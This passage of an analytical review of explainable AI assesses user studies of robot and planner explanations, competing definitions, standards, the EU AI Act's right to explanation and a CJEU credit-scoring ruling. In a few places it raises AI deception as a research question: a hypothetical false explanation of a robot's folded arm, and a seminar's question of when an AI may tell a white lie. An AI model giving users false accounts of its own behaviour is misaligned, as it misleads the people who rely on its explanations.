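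In a longer account of the study, Sreedharan and colleagues defend leaving these players out on the grounds that someone who didn't ask may have been reasoning from a different model than the one on the screen. Excluding them is fair if the aim is to test the corrections, but a real robot will have to deal with such people too. Also, all the participants could get explanations, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

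### Whether people like an explanation

Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure, and some studies measure nothing else. In the second user study by Krarup and colleagues, 20 volunteers, most of them students, engineers, programmers or researchers, asked questions about the plan for the two warehouse robots. All of them saw each new plan beside the old one, but only half saw the differences marked in colour and the costs highlighted. The median satisfaction rating, on a five-point scale, was 4 with the marking and 3 without it.

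The reported p-value for this difference, about one in ten million, is too small for a study of 20 people. It is consistent with a calculation that treats each questionnaire answer as coming from a different person. The study also tested the colours rather than the definition, because both groups received contrastive plans.

In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues asked 29 experienced roboticists to rate explanations from programs that compute a robot's path. The median rating was 6 out of 7, compared with 4 for how well the planners they already used explained failures. One explanation was that the program would have found the path the user expected if it had had 30 seconds instead of 10. Three participants wanted to know why that path took longer to find. Participants didn't have to use the explanations for anything, so they could have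 rated them highly while understanding very little.

Sreedharan and colleagues measured both satisfaction and performance in their study of simplified models. They recruited 180 people online, 30 for each of six versions of an explanation. Participants read a dialogue in which a traveller asks why a trip can't take less than an hour, then answered a timed quiz on how to speed it up. One group saw a model with all four kinds of simplification, one saw the full model, and the other four groups each saw a model with one simplification missing. The researchers excluded people who ran out of time or failed a question about the instructions.

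| Model in the explanation | People counted | Satisfied | Correct | Average time when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four simplifications | 27 | 85% | 22 (81%) | 238 s |
| Random outcomes left in | 27 | 81% | 23 (85%) | 281 s |
| Irrelevant actions left in | 27 | 81% | 24 (89%) | 370 s |
| Whole trip instead of a subgoal | 24 | 67% | 17 (71%) | 249 s |
| All facts left in | 24 | 67% | 20 (83%) | 300 s |
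| Full model | 21 | 90% | 18 (86%) | 394 s |

People who saw the full model took about two-thirds longer than those who saw the simplest one, yet they reported the highest satisfaction. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the sheer length of the text impressed them. The difference in satisfaction is small enough to be chance, but the ratings did not reflect the extra time people took.

The solid finding is that simplification saved time. Sreedharan and colleagues also report a drastic drop in correct answers with the full model, from 22 to 18, but as a share of the people counted, correct answers rose slightly. Counting everyone they excluded as a failure gives 73% correct for the simplest model and 60% for the full one, but with 30 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

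Text length doesn't account for all the results, because two versions of almost equal length had different effects. The one with irrelevant actions slowed people down but didn't lead to more mistakes. The one that followed the whole trip took little extra time, but fewer people got the answer right.

### Whether people trust the system

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, a program fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why?" lists six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of the office. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" lists only two factors, that its own card was available and that it prefers to use that one.

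The experiment compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people, who each read three scenarios about a pancake robot and three about a rescue drone. People who got contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who got full ones did. But when participants later compared the two kinds, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest.

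Participants preferred the full explanation in two of the scenarios, but in both, people who had received it were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had received no explanation.

One of these scenarios also shows how a contrastive explanation can go wrong. The robot explained why it flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it did not mention that the pancake was ready to be flipped. Winikoff suggests that this disappointed anyone who had not been thinking of tossing it.

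Trust is a hard measure to interpret. Winikoff's systems were trustworthy, so more trust was the right response, but a persuasive but empty explanation might have raised trust just as much. To tell good judgement from gullibility, an experiment must include some cases in which the system is wrong.

### Answering questions and doing the task

Newer experiments often treat understanding and attitudes separately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), for example, describes a randomized trial with 70 people and a program that learns by trial and error. The trial has separate hypotheses about participants' satisfaction, their trust, their mental effort and their ability to find the cause of the program's failures.

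Even tests of understanding can give conflicting results. In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021) compared pictures and text as ways of presenting the corrections from model reconciliation. To be sure what each participant believed, they taught everyone a faulty model of a delivery task in which, for example, planes could land anywhere and not just at hubs. Participants first made a plan with this model, then received the correction, answered seven questions about it and tried to repair their plan. Of 200 recruits, 169 provided usable results, and almost all the others had failed to make the first plan.

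| Measure | Pictures | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 |
| People who repaired their plan | 69.8% | 62.7% |
| Average time for a successful repair | 203 s | 251 s |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. Eleven people answered at least six questions correctly but failed to repair their plan. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to slips in entering the plan and conclude that the questions measure understanding better than plan repair does. But the result would be the same if people could repeat a correction but not plan with it. About a third of all participants failed to repair their plan even after learning exactly what was wrong with their model. This is a problem for a definition that assumes people can work out the best plan once their model is right.

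*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a language model put formal explanations into words. The 131 participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. They could choose from 19 activities, each worth a certain number of points, but the activities could not all fit into the afternoon. A program worked out the 224 conflicts, which are the smallest sets of activities that no plan can combine. One group chose questions from a fixed list and read answers built from templates. The other group could ask anything, and the language model translated their questions for the program and phrased the program's answers.

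The plans were about equally good, averaging 20.8 out of 27 points with the language model and 20.5 with the templates. But people rated the language model as significantly more helpful. Among those who used it, people who asked more questions also tended to score higher. The explanations may have caused this, or perhaps more motivated people both ask more questions and score higher.

Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the questions translated by GPT-4.1-mini, a much weaker model than current ones, and found 91 correct. They did not measure whether the phrased answers were correct. The definition guarantees only the conflict that the program computes, and a summary can easily misstate that conflict. If a truck can't serve both the bakery and the school and still return to the depot, a summary that leaves out the return would wrongly present the two deliveries as incompatible.

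### Predicting the plan and teaching it back

Two stricter tests are to have people predict what the system will do in a new situation and to have them explain the system to someone else. Of the planning experiments above, the travel quiz comes closest to testing prediction, because one of its correct answers required reasoning about a different starting situation. None of the experiments had people explain the system to someone else.

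The Fetch robot example shows what these tests could add. Suppose one person learns that moving requires a tucked arm, and another learns that moving requires a crouched body and that tucking lowers the body. Both explanations are complete, so both people should agree that the robot's plan is optimal, and the commander's game could not reveal the difference in their understanding. Now suppose the motor that folds the arm fails, and both people have to predict whether the robot can still deliver the block. The first will correctly say no, but the second will say yes, thinking the robot could just crouch. Asking the second person to teach a newcomer why the robot folds its arm would reveal the same mistake.

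### Small samples and toy tasks

The explainers in the first search-and-rescue study were students, and no one who gave an age in either study was over 31. Kumar and colleagues mention a user study of a tool for exploring plan properties that had only six participants. Even if none of 27 people makes a particular mistake, about one in ten people in general might still make it. Kumar and colleagues' own study was larger, with about 85 people per group, but it would have needed roughly 700 per group to reliably detect a difference in repaired plans like the one they found.

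More participants would not make the tasks more realistic. On a small map, people can check a route by eye, which is partly why Chakraborti and colleagues chose this setting for non-experts. Nobody can check a plan with hundreds of steps that way, so even if a correction makes the plan optimal in a person's model, the person may not be able to see that it is optimal.

The participants also had little reason to defend their beliefs, because the researchers had given them a faulty map or model and told them that it was, or might be, wrong. A commander who has worked in a building for ten years may be less willing to accept a robot's correction.

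### Whether a definition has to match people's habits

A defender of model reconciliation could say that how the students explained their routes doesn't matter, because people often explain things badly and a definition based on their habits would reproduce their faults. On this view, a definition is good if the explanations it prescribes help people make better decisions.

This seems right about length. Left to themselves, people listed every difference, but commanders who got the shortest complete explanation usually judged the route correctly, so the robot can probably leave the rest out. It is less convincing about content. Some of the explainers compared the route with a particular alternative, and a volunteer who used the warehouse system wanted "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else". When both the people giving explanations and the people receiving them want something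 a definition omits, researchers should at least test whether adding it helps.

The argument also needs evidence that explanations improve decisions, which requires a comparison with people who get no explanation. Most of the planning studies above gave every group some kind of explanation. Winikoff included a group without one, but measured attitudes instead of decisions. Fouilhé and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations based on conflicts were more effective than none, and the other definitions need similar results.

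An explanation can improve users' decisions without being a good explanation. For example, a false explanation of the Fetch robot's folded arm could stop users from driving the robot with its arm out.

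## Getting research communities, standards bodies and courts to agree

Some researchers would call that false story about the arm a bad explanation, and others would say it is not an explanation at all. A single project can settle this by picking a definition, but certifiers, regulators and judges have to deal with many projects, which have picked different definitions or none.

### How few papers define their aim

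In 2016 the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (not the philosopher Peter Lipton) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers called models interpretable as if everyone knew what the word meant, although they used it for several distinct ideas. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, held between 2023 and 2025. About 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, and 11% contained a formal definition of explainability or interpretability. Roughly 20% were mainly theoretical, but the theory usually concerned side issues.

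The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to do the counting. They selected papers whose abstracts contained words such as "explainable" and used the model to discard those not mainly about explainability. For each remaining paper, the model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what the authors claimed to have done, not how well they had done it. To check the model, the researchers picked 25 of its answers at random and answered the same questions themselves. Their answers matched the model's on 22 of the 25 (88%).

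That is a weak check for a figure as low as 11%. If the model were wrong 12% of the time, whether or not a paper had a definition, it would have reported definitions in 12% of the papers even if none had one. If all its errors were missed definitions, the true share would be about 23%. A paper can also rely on someone else's definition without restating it. The exact figure therefore means little, but even at 23%, most papers would have no formal definition of their own. The same method found formal definitions in none of the papers at a 2025 computer vision conference and in about 4% of those at a 2025 language processing conference.

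Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, who had used tools that explain a model after training. Together they had used 40 methods. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had not checked whether theirs were correct.

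Yet 26 of the 34 said that the method had helped them moderately or significantly. People may be able to do useful work without a definition, or they may be unable to tell when an explanation has misled them. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which data scientists were enthusiastic about tools they misunderstood. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, because its results are self-reported and people with good experiences may have been more willing to take part.

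### Collecting the definitions

In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (2022), Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues collected published definitions and invited 18 experts from fields such as law, sociology and medicine to work towards common ones. The paper lists six works that treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms and eight that separate them.

The eight do not all make the same distinction. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the familiar one between models that people can read and opaque models that are explained after the fact, and she warns that such explanations may mislead. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two steps in using any model, explanation, which describes facts, and interpretation, which gives that description a meaning.

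Graziani and colleagues propose calling an AI system interpretable if someone can translate its workings and results into language that people understand, "without affecting the validity of the system". They adapted this definition from mathematical logic, where one theory interprets another if a translation turns every theorem of the second into a theorem of the first. Logicians can prove that such a translation succeeds, but the AI version has no comparable test and allows approximations.

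Their table of agreed terms also keeps separate entries for fields with other requirements. In sociology, interpretability has to involve a relationship of trust between person and machine. In EU law, it means supplying meaningful information about a system's logic and consequences. An engineer and a sociologist who both use the table could still reach opposite verdicts on a system that has an excellent translation but that nobody trusts.

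In *Formalising Explainability and Interpretability* (2026), Pieri, Baryannis and Papadakis instead split published definitions into units of meaning and sorted these under four headings: the AI system, the human user, the interaction between them, and the context. The headings resemble the blanks in the requirements engineers' templates. Under "AI system", they distinguish a model's structure, its inner workings and its mapping from inputs to outputs. The distinction matters because two networks can share a mapping and work differently inside.

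Pieri and colleagues conclude that interpretability and explainability overlap too much in the literature to be separated cleanly. If they are right, a vote on how to define the two words would achieve little. Authors would do better to state which of the units they mean, and could then use either word.

### Four groups at one seminar

Even researchers who all study programs that choose sequences of actions disagree about what an explanation is, which is more surprising than disagreement between lawyers and engineers. In September 2024, 27 of these researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work towards a shared account of explanation for such programs. They included Krarup, Sreedharan and Vasileiou, whose definitions of plan explanations appear in earlier sections. *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, by Baier, Keane and colleagues, reports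 on the meeting.

The organisers put the same questions to groups from planning, robotics, cognitive science and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The table shows the groups' answers to two of the questions.

| Group | What is sequential decision making? | What about the environment may need explaining? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | an agent generates a sequence of decisions, each chosen to optimize an objective given a history | the model of the environment, other agents and the user |
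| Robotics | a series of decisions towards an objective, each of which affects later states and decisions | physical limits, and failures of sensors and motors |
| Reinforcement learning | an agent makes successive decisions in response to successive observations, usually towards a goal | how actions change the state, and what earns a reward |
| Cognitive science | transitions between states, with choices that lead to decisions | nothing beyond a model of the user |

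The answers to the first question are similar but classify some cases differently. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses among slot machines whose odds never change. The reinforcement learning group held that a problem is sequential only if the environment has a state worth tracking, so this problem does not qualify, though it would if the odds drifted. It seems to qualify under the planning group's wording, because the program uses earlier results to pick each machine. The cognitive scientists added that some sequential tasks may involve no decision.

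The organisers then wrote a summary to cover everyone. In it, an agent makes a series of related decisions over time to optimize some goal, objective or reward, and earlier decisions, current observations or expected future states can influence each decision. The groups could all accept this definition partly because it excludes so little. It again includes the slot machine program, and Baier and colleagues, who use almost the same definition in their 2026 overview, accept that even a single decision trivially meets it.

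They also agreed that users may need explanations of both the decisions and the algorithm that made them, but they had different details in mind. If someone asked why the Fetch robot folded its arm, a planning researcher might show that the plan is valid. A roboticist might report the robot's estimate of its own position. If the robot had learned the behaviour, a reinforcement learning researcher might look for the training examples that led it to fold its arm.

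Participants accepted that no single goal suits every explanation, and that researchers need both formal measures and studies with people. One group proposed an "xAI Gym", a shared collection of tasks, agents, explanation goals and known answers. It would report several qualities of each method, because the group feared that researchers competing for a single score would stop learning from it.

They left a lot open, including a general theory of explanation and a good way to evaluate explanations. They wanted systems to explain side effects but had no clear definition of one. They also asked when an AI system may tell a white lie, and noted that leaving something out can count as lying. Model reconciliation depends on leaving things out. For example, the shortest complete explanation of the Fetch robot's plan is "moving requires a tucked arm", which deliberately omits two true corrections.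 A community that counted this as lying would have to reject the definition or accept some lies.

The seminar was meant to produce a shared taxonomy, and the organisers still call for one in their 2026 overview. They also ask when a system should explain itself, and how it should explain changes of plan and events that its model did not include. Baier and colleagues are more hopeful about the methods. They argue that every method they survey could in principle work in the neighbouring fields, but few researchers have, for example, tried using model reconciliation for programs that learn by trial and error. Some of the fragmentation therefore seems to come from researchers not reading each other's papers, which is easier to change than a conflict of principle.

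### What standards and laws require

Researchers can leave such questions open, but a company that has to certify a product or answer a customer's complaint cannot.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a joint vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022). It defines explainability as the property of an AI system to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. A note adds that this should answer "why?" without arguing that the system's choice was optimal. The definition therefore leaves out optimality, which a complete explanation in model reconciliation has to establish.

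It also leaves "important" undefined. Suppose the bank's loan program refuses an applicant with a high income, a past default and no guarantor. Income is not part of any sufficient reason for the refusal, because the program refuses everyone who has a default and no guarantor. But if the three features are independent and equally likely to be present or absent, as before, income has a Shapley value of 1/12 in the applicant's favour. Whether income was an important factor therefore depends on which definition the tester uses.

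People working on later ISO/IEC standards discussed a stricter wording, under which a system must *correctly* produce the reasons for its behaviour. This wording would exclude the false story about the robot's arm. A tester would still need a way to establish the correct reasons, so Haufe and colleagues call for formal correctness criteria.

IEEE 7001 (2021), the engineering association IEEE's standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets levels of transparency for several groups, such as users and accident investigators. One level for users requires a function that briefly explains what the system has just done, and the next requires one that explains what it would do in a given situation. A tester could easily check whether the Fetch robot has a "why did you do that?" button. But the standard does not prescribe a method for producing the answer, so the answers "the robot cannot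 drive with its arm out" and "the search ranked tucking highest" might both pass.

#### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring. People can demand an explanation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The organization that uses the system, such as a bank, must provide it, not the company that built the system.

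Under the European Union's original timetable, Article 86 of the AI Act was to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, an amending regulation postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules for uses such as hiring and access to essential services now apply from 2 December 2027. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) states that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates.

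Article 86 therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A bank could argue that nobody can invoke the right until those rules apply, and a court would have to decide whether that is correct.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late standards as one reason companies found compliance harder than expected. Lawmakers had left much of the technical detail to standards bodies. The terms "meaningful" and "main elements" do not specify whether a bank should send a sufficient reason, a list of scores or advice on what to change.

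#### A judgment on credit scores

The EU's highest court has already heard a case about an older right. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to fully automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about "the logic involved". The case began in Austria, where a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment worked.

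In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

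This judgment can decide some disputes. A bank cannot satisfy the refused loan applicant with the program's source code or a printout of a neural network's arithmetic. "With a guarantor, you would have got the loan" would probably be acceptable. "Without the default, you would have got the loan" might be too, although clearing the default would not help if the applicant's income also fell. The Court gave no rule for choosing between these two explanations.

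A judge may not need a formal definition of explanation. A court decides whether a particular applicant received enough information, and later judges can compare their cases with that decision. A standards body has a harder task, because testers must apply its criterion to every product before anyone has complained.

### Whether the field needs one definition

Palacio and colleagues argue that researchers cannot compare methods until they share a vocabulary. They point to the neighbouring field of adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an image that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers there proposed many defences without agreeing on how large the changes could be or what the attacker could know. Others soon showed that many of the defences did not work, and researchers are now trying to state these assumptions explicitly.

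Their own definition of explanation is the process of describing facts in a way that helps a person understand something related to those facts. A heat map that scores the pixels of a photograph describes facts about a network. Someone who concludes from the heat map that the network recognized a chicken by its beak has interpreted that description. The distinction is useful because the heat map may be accurate even when the conclusion is wrong.

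But this definition requires the explanation to be for a human. When only machines use the information, Palacio and colleagues call it verification. The definition would therefore exclude the explanations of correctness that Kambhampati and Hendler's planner used to repair its own plans, and the heuristic explanations that ARC designs for algorithms. Planning researchers would have to rename work that goes back to 1992, and it is hard to see what they would gain.

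Moshkovitz and colleagues also want researchers to establish foundations before developing new methods. They consider the objection that deep learning's methods came before its theory, which is still catching up. They reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress because new methods predicted better on shared tests. Explainability has no such signal, so they expect more methods to add to the confusion. They also consider the objection that quick experiments help practitioners sooner, and answer that foundations prevent wasted work on dead ends. This reply is weaker, since most of the practitioners they surveyed said that existing methods had helped.

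In *Social Construction of XAI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2022) argue that a single definition is neither feasible nor desirable at this stage. They rely on a theory from the sociology of technology, in which different groups give the same invention different meanings until one meaning prevails. In the theory's best-known example, athletic young men found the high-wheeled bicycles of the nineteenth century exciting, while many other people thought them dangerous. The lower bicycle that replaced them addressed the second group's concern. Ehsan and Riedl fear that standardizing explainability too early will stifle innovation and lead the field to premature conclusions.

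The record gives them some support. Suppose that in 2017 a standards body had made Shapley values the official measure of a feature's importance, before Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such scores can fail to show how a model responds to small changes, and before Huang and Marques-Silva published their counterexamples. Companies might now have to produce scores that don't answer their customers' questions.

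The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ehsan and Riedl object to a single definition for the whole field. Moshkovitz and colleagues list a formal definition of explanation among the open problems and call it the "holy grail", but they ask much less of each paper. It should state what is being explained and to whom, in words if mathematics does not fit, and make claims that an experiment could refute. A field can do this and still have many definitions. The fill-in-the-blank templates from requirements engineering are one way to organize it.

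### Disputes about words, purposes and facts

Before trying to agree, people need to know what kind of disagreement they have, because a shared vocabulary can resolve only some of them.

Some disputes are about what a word means. Graziani and colleagues imagine engineers and legislators judging how transparent a car is. The engineers think of the pistons and how the parts form an engine. The legislators think of what a driver needs to know to start, steer and stop the car. The two groups may agree on all the facts about the car, and their dispute ends once each explains what it means by "transparent".

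Other disagreements are about purposes. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion in a breast scan. If the radiologist has already found the lesion, the map adds nothing about risk factors or what to do next. A developer might be satisfied with the same map, because it shows that the network responds to the lesion and not to a mark at the edge of the image. Neither clearer wording nor an experiment on the map would reconcile these two needs. Someone has to decide which need the product should serve, or provide two explanations.

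Resolving a factual dispute requires evidence. To find out whether a heat map reflects what a network does, researchers can scramble the network's weights and see whether the map changes. They can also alter the highlighted pixels and see whether the prediction changes, or retrain the network without those pixels and see whether it gets worse. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a method may pass some of these tests and fail others, which leads researchers to opposite conclusions about its faithfulness. Others can check each result by rerunning the test, but that won't settle which test should count as measuring "faithfulness", because the answer depends on how researchers define the word and for what purpose.

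One complaint can involve all of these. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that income was a main element of the decision, and the applicant disputes it. They may mean different things by "main element". The bank may also want to show that it considered everything, while the applicant wants to know what to change before applying again. Whether a different income would have changed the decision is a question of fact, which a court with access to the program can answer by running it again with different incomes. The program refuses this applicant at any income because they have a past default and no guarantor.
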